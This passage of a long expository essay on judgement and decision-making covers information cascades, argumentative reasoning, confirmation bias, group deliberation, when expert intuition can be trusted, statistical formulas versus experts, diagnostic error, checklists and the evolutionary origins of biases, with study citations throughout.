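The first two hints are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third banker starts afresh. The group is therefore four times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, so it will be wrong one time in five, however large it is. On average, fewer than four bankers use their own hints before a cascade starts. (Bikhchandani and colleagues had people who were torn toss a coin, which hides some of the hints and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to two in seven.)

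The result is very different if people vote separately and someone counts the votes.

| Number of people | Majority of separate votes is right | Last person is right when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% |
| 11 | 88% | 80% |
| 21 | 94% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A queue of a million bankers is thus about as reliable as five who vote separately. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) stress in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that the queue's agreement is also fragile. After two refusals, the odds that refusing is right are 4 to 1. A public report in the firm's favour, no more reliable than one private hint, would cut them to 2 to 1. The next banker with a favourable hint would then face even odds, and would lend.

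In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with students who drew balls from one of two urns, without being told which, and took turns announcing their guesses. Each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn. Cascades developed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier choices gave people a reason to ignore their own draw, and in some of these cascades people chose the wrong urn.

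Other experiments suggest that people give up their own information reluctantly. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than Bayesian reasoning did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object in *Do We Follow Others when We Should* that Weizsäcker's test can find errors where there were none, but their later analysis also found that people overweight their own signals, to a lesser degree.

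Stubbornness of this kind loses the stubborn person money but helps everyone who decides later, because acting on a hint reveals it to them. If the third banker has a good hint, the odds are still 2 to 1 against the loan, so a slightly stubborn banker would lend and break the cascade.

Some people make the opposite mistake and count the same information twice. In Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, participants estimated the sum of everyone's hints so far. Each needed only to add their own hint to the previous person's answer, which already included the earlier ones. Three quarters did this, but the rest treated earlier answers as separate evidence.

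Seeing other people's choices can still be useful. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), groups guessed the main colour of the balls in an urn over 20 rounds. Even when everyone could see all the evidence, people guessed better if they could also see one another's guesses. They relied on those guesses mainly when the evidence was nearly balanced. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when both guesses and evidence were public, but not when people could see only others' guesses.

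### Kidneys that nobody accepted

Patients in the United States who need a kidney transplant wait in a queue, and when a donor kidney becomes available, each in turn can accept or refuse it. In 2010, Juanjuan Zhang analysed these decisions and found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign that the kidney was poor and so were more likely to refuse it too. But an earlier patient may have refused because of their own health or because the kidney was a bad match for them. Zhang concluded that these inferences led to poor use of kidneys despite the shortage. In simulations, patients used kidneys more efficiently when they knew why earlier patients had refused them.

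Patients had good reason to pay attention to the refusals, since some kidneys really are poor, but they couldn't tell why a particular kidney had been refused. A cascade is also only one reason people act alike. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal makes it riskier for others to leave their money in. Bhui and colleagues list this as a general way rationality fails, since less rational behaviour spreads further when people gain by reinforcing each other's actions.

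### Reasoning as a tool for argument

If people give the reasons for their choices, others can check those reasons. In 2011, Hugo Mercier, a psychologist, and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. People benefit from what others tell them, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying. An argument lets listeners accept a claim without trusting the speaker, because they can judge for themselves whether the claim follows from things they already believe.

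The theory offers an explanation for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone reasoning alone to find the truth should look for evidence on both sides, but someone trying to persuade others mainly needs evidence for their own side and can leave the objections to the listener. Mercier argues that people are less biased when they evaluate arguments than when they produce them, so reasoning works better the more a group disagrees.

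The best-known evidence comes from the card selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"? Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. (People do far better at versions about catching cheats, for reasons that psychologists dispute.)

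In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of students working alone solved the Wason selection task, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six students (75 per cent). Only about 40 per cent of groups that size would be expected to include someone who could solve it alone, so the groups did more than adopt their best member's answer.

Discussing reasons seems to be essential. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier found that many people adopted the right answer after reading an argument for it, with no confident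 speaker present, though a confident member might also sway a group. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that people in several countries, including European managers and psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated how much discussion improves performance on the card task.

In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments. This supports the claim that people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own.

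However, people are also biased when they judge other people's evidence. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Discussion may therefore work best on logic puzzles, because people have no strong feelings about the answer and a good argument can settle it.

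Even excellent group performance doesn't establish why reasoning evolved. People can use reasoning to plan a hunt or diagnose a broken tool, and if it improved such decisions, selection could have favoured it even if people never used it to argue. Some critics accept that reasoning may have begun as argument but hold that it later came to serve reflective thinking. In 2020, the philosopher Uwe Peters offered another explanation for confirmation bias, that it helps people change others and their surroundings to match their beliefs. For example, a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted may teach the pupil in a way that makes the belief true.

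### When it pays to choose a friendly source

Confirmation bias may also help a person who is not trying to persuade anybody. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, asked which source of evidence gives someone the smallest chance of choosing the wrong one of two hypotheses. In their model, the best source is neutral when both hypotheses seem equally likely, and it leans further towards a hypothesis as that hypothesis becomes more probable. Someone who keeps choosing sources this way needs very little memory, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of sources consulted.

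Brody and colleagues use the mathematics of quantum theory, but ordinary probability can also show why a friendly source may help. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that energy prices will rise. A neutral newspaper predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time, whichever way prices go. If it predicts a fall, the odds of a rise drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The reader therefore expects a rise whatever the newspaper predicts, and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as without it. Another newspaper leans towards predicting rises, and does so 95 per cent of the time when prices are going to rise and 55 per cent of the time when they are going to fall. When this newspaper predicts a fall, the reader should believe it, because it rarely predicts a fall when prices are going to rise. The reader will then be wrong only 15 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55).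 The political scientist Randall Calvert made a similar point about biased advisers in 1985.

The reader benefits only if they know how the newspaper leans and change their mind when it contradicts them. Someone who reads a newspaper that leans their way and dismisses its rare bad news gains nothing. The result also concerns a single reader. If a whole committee relies on the same newspaper, its members share the newspaper's mistakes, and their majority vote is no better than one person's judgement.

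Brody and colleagues also cite a 2024 simulation in which a moderate confirmation bias helped groups make decisions, depending on how scarce resources were. But they note that in human studies the bias doesn't always respond to rewards as such explanations predict.

### Intuitions about trade

Institutions also depend on what people believe about exchange. If a shop gets a coat for $60 and sells it for $80 to someone who values it at $100, both sides gain $20, yet many people see the shop's profit as the customer's loss. In 2018, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen tried to explain this belief and similar ones, such as the beliefs that one country gains from trade only if another loses and that immigrants take jobs from local people.

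Boyer and Petersen argue that the human mind evolved for exchange between people who knew each other, could remember past favours and avoid anyone who cheated. Large markets connect strangers, so people lack the usual signs that a partner is trustworthy. News about trade between countries may also trigger intuitions about rival groups, in which a stronger neighbour is a threat. On this account, few people work out their views on trade from evidence, and most accept and pass on views that fit these intuitions.

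The psychologist Samuel Johnson objected in a commentary that zero-sum beliefs have simpler causes. People may confuse wealth with money, so whoever ends up with the cash seems to have won, or they may fail to consider why the buyer wanted the goods. Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil later found that people asked about simple exchanges of goods and services consistently thought buyers benefited less often than sellers. Rivalry between groups can't explain this, because the exchanges didn't involve any. The result is also hard to explain with the mismatch account, since a mind that evolved for exchange between individuals should understand a simple purchase.

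Opinions about trade also change too quickly for evolved intuitions alone to explain them. Gallup polls found that 41 per cent of Americans saw foreign trade mainly as an opportunity in 2008, compared with 81 per cent in 2025. And some people who fear trade are right about its effect on them, though they may be wrong about its effect on the country as a whole. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports explained a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

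### Votes, critics and disagreement

An institution can prevent cascades by collecting people's judgements before they see each other's. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures several times. When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted these estimates more without good reason.

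In 2007, the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration began voting simultaneously. Before that, members often voted aloud in turn. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the older votes and concluded that some members had followed earlier voters against their own assessment. A simultaneous or secret vote prevents this, but it doesn't make the members' evidence independent. If they have all read only the manufacturer's summary, their votes will reflect its errors.

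Voting before any discussion also means that people vote without learning what the others know, but ordinary discussion often fails to bring out this information. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and only the combined facts reveal the best option. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Members spent too much time on facts that everybody knew.

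Groups are less likely to settle on a wrong choice when their members disagree at the start. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job applicants, a task in which members must pool what each of them knows to identify the best option. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when nobody had initially preferred the right one, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, likewise concludes that discussion helps most when members share incentives but disagree.

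When nobody disagrees, a manager can tell someone to argue the other side. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that an assigned critic led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced someone assigned to disagree. Listeners may discount objections they know the critic doesn't believe. Appointing people who really disagree is therefore likely to work better than assigning someone to play the critic.

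Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberal residents of Boulder, Colorado, and conservative residents of Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in separate groups. Afterward, members of each group held more extreme views and differed less from one another.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested a way to combine discussion with independence at a public event in Buenos Aires. More than 5,000 people first answered factual questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Discussion let people compare reasons within each group, and because the groups worked separately, a mistake in one didn't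 spread to the others.

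## When trained intuition can be trusted at work

A nurse in a newborn unit feels that something is wrong with an infant whose blood tests are normal. She can't explain the feeling to her colleagues, and if the baby has an infection, a delay could be dangerous. She must decide whether the feeling alone is enough reason to wake a doctor.

### Stable cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. The American psychologist Gary Klein studied people who relied on it successfully, such as fire commanders. After several years of looking for the source of their disagreement, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed about most things. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue reminds people of something they have learned and so gives them the answer.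 By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which is why a good move often occurs to them at once.

This kind of recognition requires cues with a stable relationship to what the person wants to know, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. The relationship can be stable without being certain. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but good bets still pay off more often than bad ones. Practice can't make up for missing cues, so a gambler who has watched a fair roulette wheel for 30 years predicts it no better than a beginner. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, so a doctor who sees thousands of routine cases may still be poor at unusual ones.

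Kahneman and Klein deliberately left confidence off the list. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so several weak, redundant pieces of evidence can be very convincing.

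Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Doctors are overconfident too. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American physicians to diagnose two easier cases and two harder ones. The physicians got 55 per cent of the easier cases right and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

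### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. His example of a wicked environment is a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, where a physician became famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. The physician's predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

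In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random variation. One of their main examples of a wicked environment is a manager who hires staff and sees only how the successful applicants perform.

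Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would do a job well, and a manager's instinct about them is no better than chance. She hires the 50 she likes best, and 35 of them do well, so she seems to be right 70 per cent of the time. Another 35 of those she rejected would have done well, but she never sees them at work. If she gives the people she hires the best mentors, her success rate will rise further. After 20 years she may be very confident in her instinct even though it has not improved.

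Experience can mislead a hiring manager if the applicants change. A criterion that used to identify good workers may no longer do so after a local university lowers its admission standards. Also, if she abandons a new procedure after one bad week, she will never find out whether it would have worked.

A wicked environment is worse for judgement than an unpredictable one. Someone who can't predict anything may eventually notice, but the typhoid doctor constantly saw what looked like proof that his method worked. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In earlier experiments, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another gave fairly accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong.

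### Five occupations compared

Heat, smoke and sound are good cues in a fire because they depend physically on what is burning, and commanders soon see whether an order has worked. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They examined 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. In 127 cases, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually worked. Officers compared options in only 18 cases, eight of them at a huge oil pumping station fire unlike anything the crews had met before.

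One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on the flames at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together in the usual way.

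Stories like this one can make intuition look better than it is, because interviewers are less likely to hear about an officer who evacuated a house that then stayed standing. *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) relied less on memory, using head-mounted cameras worn by 23 British commanders at 33 incidents. At 27 of them, the commander went straight from assessing the situation to acting, although official guidance called for a planning stage in between. Neither study measured whether the decisions were good. The case for trusting fire commanders' intuition therefore depends mainly on the stable cues and quick feedback their work provides.

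In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but couldn't explain how. When the researchers asked about particular cases in detail, they found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. This is good evidence that the cues exist, but interviews about sick babies can't show how often the same nurses suspected infection in healthy ones.

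Weather forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for learning, at least when they predict the next few days. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained, and can check whether rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days given that forecast. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

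Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued between 2008 and 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the average next-day forecast gave a 20.1 per cent chance of rain, and it rained 21.8 per cent of the time. They also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (average squared error of the forecasts / average squared error of always quoting the usual frequency of rain)

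A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who knows only how often it usually rains scores 0. In the cooler months, the Service scored 0.47 one day ahead, 0.41 two days ahead and 0.33 three days ahead. Most of its probabilities still failed a strict statistical test of accuracy, and its forecasts tended to underestimate the chance of rain.

Stock pickers get prompt feedback but lack stable cues. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes comparing the results of about 25 wealth advisers at one firm over eight years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to do well each year. But the correlation between their results in any two years averaged 0.01, practically zero, even though the firm rewarded good years as if they showed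 skill.

Political forecasters do badly for a different mix of reasons. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made more than 80,000 probability estimates over many years. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Feedback on such forecasts arrives late, and an expert can often argue that events nearly went the other way. Kahneman and Klein conclude that history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

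Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament that scored thousands of volunteers on their answers to precise questions, mostly about the following year. Some volunteers were consistently good. *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that the best of them were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. So people can become skilled at predicting some political events when the questions are short-term and the answers are clear.

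Kahneman and Klein's conditions are hard to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term politics is unpredictable largely from experts' failure to predict it. An organisation with a new kind of task has no such record, so its best course is to write down predictions and score them against what happens before relying on anybody's instinct.

The conditions apply to tasks rather than job titles. James Shanteau's 1992 review found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced.

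### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included college success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two performed about equally well in the other 65. Experts were therefore clearly worse in slightly less than half of the studies, though when the two perform about equally well, a formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper to use.

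Later studies have mostly had similar results. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies of hiring in which experts and formulas used the same information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' overall judgements. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that a computer model could cut pre-trial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Like the hiring manager, judges get only partial feedback, because they learn what happens to defendants they release but not what those they jail would have done.

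Feedback seems to explain some of the exceptions. Also in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial risk program, and that a formula using only age and number of past convictions matched both. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replicated the comparison in 2020. Volunteers again did well when they learned after each case whether they were right, but formulas did better on three other datasets. The formulas' advantage was especially large when volunteers received no immediate feedback.

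Formulas win because they are consistent and can give each cue the right weight. A simplified version of what psychologists call the lens model equation separates the two advantages:

accuracy = predictability × weighting × consistency

Each quantity is a correlation and here ranges from 0 to 1. Predictability measures how closely the outcome follows the best weighting of the cues. Weighting measures how closely a person's usual weights resemble the best ones. Consistency measures how reliably the person applies their usual weights from case to case. The equation leaves out anything the person knows beyond the cues.

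If predictability is 0.6, weighting is 0.9 and consistency is 0.7, the person's accuracy is 0.38. A formula that applied the person's own weights the same way every time would score 0.54. The best weights would raise this only to 0.60, so most of the improvement comes from consistency.

In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' diagnoses were known independently. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians judged similar cases differently on different occasions.

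Simple formulas are also less likely than people to mistake chance patterns for real ones. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have their main advantage where cues are weak. People usually find strong, simple cues themselves if they get enough quick feedback. Formulas also do better when a task is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses, which is why some airports use automatic trains.

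A formula needs a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. It also needs testing. Bickel and colleagues found that The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which its computers produced without human adjustment, did worse than always quoting the usual frequency of rain.

Weather forecasting also shows how the advantage of human judgement can shrink as formulas improve. Novak, Bailey and colleagues found in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* that over two decades, human forecasters' next-day predictions of heavy rain scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than those of two American computer models. But in 2012 the forecasters did no better than a program that combined several models and corrected for their past errors. NOAA's *National Blend of Models* now gives American forecasters a calibrated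 combination of models as a starting point.

An expert can notice facts that a formula lacks, but people don't reliably tell when such facts justify overruling the formula. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with artificial intelligence did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone did better than the AI.

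### Stopping too soon in diagnosis

In *How Doctors Think* (2007), the physician Jerome Groopman describes a woman in her sixties who came to an Arizona emergency department with a slight fever, breathing very fast. Her doctor had seen dozens of people with viral pneumonia in the previous few weeks. Her chest X-ray was clear and her white blood cell count was normal, but her blood was slightly acidic. The doctor diagnosed early viral pneumonia and admitted her. A colleague then recognised aspirin poisoning, which causes fast breathing and acidic blood. She had mentioned taking a few aspirin for a cold, but had taken far more.

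Doctors call this premature closure, which means they stop considering alternatives once one diagnosis seems to fit. The doctor was right to think of pneumonia first. Suppose that, during the outbreak, a patient who was breathing fast was 50 times as likely to have the virus as aspirin poisoning. Suppose also that the later findings, including the clear X-ray and acidic blood, would occur together in 1 per cent of patients with the virus and 60 per cent of those with aspirin poisoning. The odds of the virus against aspirin poisoning would then be 50 × 1 to 1 × 60, or 5 to 6, making aspirin poisoning slightly more likely. His mistake was to fit the later findings to his first idea instead of asking what else would explain them.

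In 2005, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, 90 of which had injured the patient. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 of the errors, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others. Organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65. The study included only errors, so it doesn't show how often stopping early leads to the right diagnosis, which may be most of the time.

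Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may also be too quick to see premature closure. In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues gave doctors case histories with different endings. The doctors found about twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they disagreed about which biases were present. The frequency of diagnostic error itself is better established for very ill patients. In 2024, Andrew Auerbach and colleagues reported on their review of the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American hospitals. They found that 23 per cent had experienced a diagnostic error.

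Software can now do much better than doctors on some difficult cases. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system built from language models on 304 published cases, in which it had to ask for each piece of information. One part of the system looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. At its most accurate setting, the system diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians who were not allowed to look anything up averaged 20 per cent. The published cases were unusually hard, so the gap may be smaller for everyday illness.

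### Checklists, structure and training

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud at three points in an operation. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent, after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. But the study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements at the same time could have contributed.

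David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2014, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario. The 30-day death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of up to a fifth, but not with anything like the halving seen in 2009.

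The hospitals may have used the list differently. Those in the earlier study had volunteered and trained their teams, whereas Ontario required its hospitals to report their use of a checklist. A team can tick boxes without discussing anything. The strongest evidence for the checklist comes from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments adopted it in random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent.

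These studies provide little evidence about faulty intuition, because the surgical list mainly reminds people of steps they already know. Larrick and Feiler describe a more relevant experiment, in which junior doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs more accurately if they first read a list of the visible signs. The list presumably drew their attention to things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, which suggests that a list that helps beginners can disrupt experts who already know where to look.

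Structured decisions keep human judgement but control the order in which people use information. An employer can ask every applicant the same questions and score each answer before forming an overall opinion. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. This strongly supports using structured interviews when many applicants compete for similar jobs.

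For single decisions, Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, which Klein devised. Before starting a project, the team imagines that the project has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves once a plan has support.

Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council tells commanders to take a few seconds to check that a decision is appropriate and safe before acting on it. In 2015, Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and Robert Honey tested training in this kind of check, using virtual scenarios and staged fires. Commanders who received it made more explicit plans and thought further ahead than those with standard training, although this doesn't show that their decisions were better.

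Training people to recognise their biases has less support. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) screened 52 studies and found only 12 that checked whether the benefits lasted at least two weeks. Eleven of these used computer games or videos. Most found that games still reduced bias at the last test, at most 12 weeks after training. Simply telling people about biases had little effect.

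Only one of the 12 studies tested whether the training changed behaviour on a different kind of task. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues had 290 students play a game that taught them about confirmation bias and other errors. Up to 52 days later, the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the game. Trained students were 19 per cent less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Korteling and colleagues suspect the trained students had learned a narrow rule about testing hypotheses, and conclude that there is too little evidence that such training improves decisions in real life.

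Training may work better when people then practise the task it is meant to improve. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on volunteers in Tetlock's forecasting tournament who had received an hour or less of instruction, including advice to start from base rates. In each of four years, their forecasts over the following months were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The volunteers also made forecasts and received scores throughout, so the training prepared them for a kind learning environment.

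### Which method for which task

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cues, long practice, prompt feedback and little time | A commander inside a burning house | Intuition, with a quick check for anything that doesn't fit |
| Steps that people forget, or a situation in which their feelings mislead them | Counting sponges; flying in cloud | Simple explicit rule |
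| Many similar cases, weak cues and a measurable outcome | Personal loans; first selection of job applicants | Formula, tested on new cases |
| An unfamiliar problem, with time to think | A patient whose symptoms fit no common disease | Slow analysis of several explanations |
| An outcome that nobody can predict well | Next year's share prices | Simple explicit rule, such as dividing money equally |

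## How strong the evidence for an evolutionary origin is

The claim that evolved heuristics mislead people assumes that natural selection shaped a tendency, or the capacities behind it. That assumption needs its own evidence, since an employer, for example, can test whether managers' hunches about applicants are any good without learning where the hunches come from. Researchers have looked for such evidence especially closely in two cases: people's reluctance to part with what they have, and their skill at catching cheats.

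### What would support the claim

In 1966, the American biologist George Williams warned that a trait's usefulness doesn't show that selection produced it. A flying fish must return to the water to survive, but gravity is enough to bring it down. Williams thought biologists should call a trait an adaptation only if it suits a problem too precisely for chance to explain. Researchers look for six kinds of evidence that a tendency of judgement is an adaptation.

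| Evidence | Why it helps | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A model in which the bias raised fitness | Selection could have favoured the bias | A modeller who is free to choose the assumptions |
| Close fit between the bias and a past problem | Chance rarely produces a detailed fit | Learning, which also fits behaviour to problems |
| Presence in very different cultures | The bias doesn't depend on one way of life | Experiences that all people share |
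| Appearance early in childhood | Children have had little time to learn it | Fast learning |
| Presence in related species | A common ancestor may have had it | Similar lives, or similar training in a laboratory |
| A new prediction that came true | Nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit | A rival theory that predicts the same thing |

An adaptation needn't pass every test. Women don't produce milk until adulthood, for example, and nobody doubts that milk production is an adaptation.

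The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the bias is an adaptation than if people learn it. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and an adaptation would appear in every culture 90 per cent of the time and a learned habit 60 per cent of the time. Finding the bias in every culture then raises the odds of adaptation only to 1.5 to 1, while finding a culture without it lowers them to 1 to 4. If a surprising prediction would succeed 60 per cent of the time for an adaptation and 10 per cent of the time for a learned habit, its success would raise the odds from even to 6 to 1.

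### Losses and possessions

Loss aversion leads many people to refuse a 50-50 bet that would win them $110 or lose them $100. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, cite estimates that people weigh losses about 2.3 to 2.7 times as heavily as equal gains. At a ratio of 2.5, a person would risk $100 on a 50-50 bet only if they could win at least $250.

The endowment effect is the tendency to value things more because one owns them. In 1989, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90 per cent of each group kept what they had, although people who could choose either item split about evenly. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since giving up the mug feels like a loss. In support, *Preschoolers and the Endowment Effect* cites brain research that links the effect to a region associated with predicting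 loss.

Theorists can readily explain why selection might have favoured the endowment effect. A 2005 model by Steffen Huck and colleagues showed that people who overvalue their possessions can drive harder bargains. The legal scholar Owen Jones and the primatologist Sarah Brosnan suggested that trade was dangerous before courts existed, because someone who handed over an axe might get nothing back. They expected the effect to be strongest for things that matter to survival. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments that fit this prediction. Chimpanzees showed the effect with food but not with toys, and with tools only when they could use them immediately to get food.

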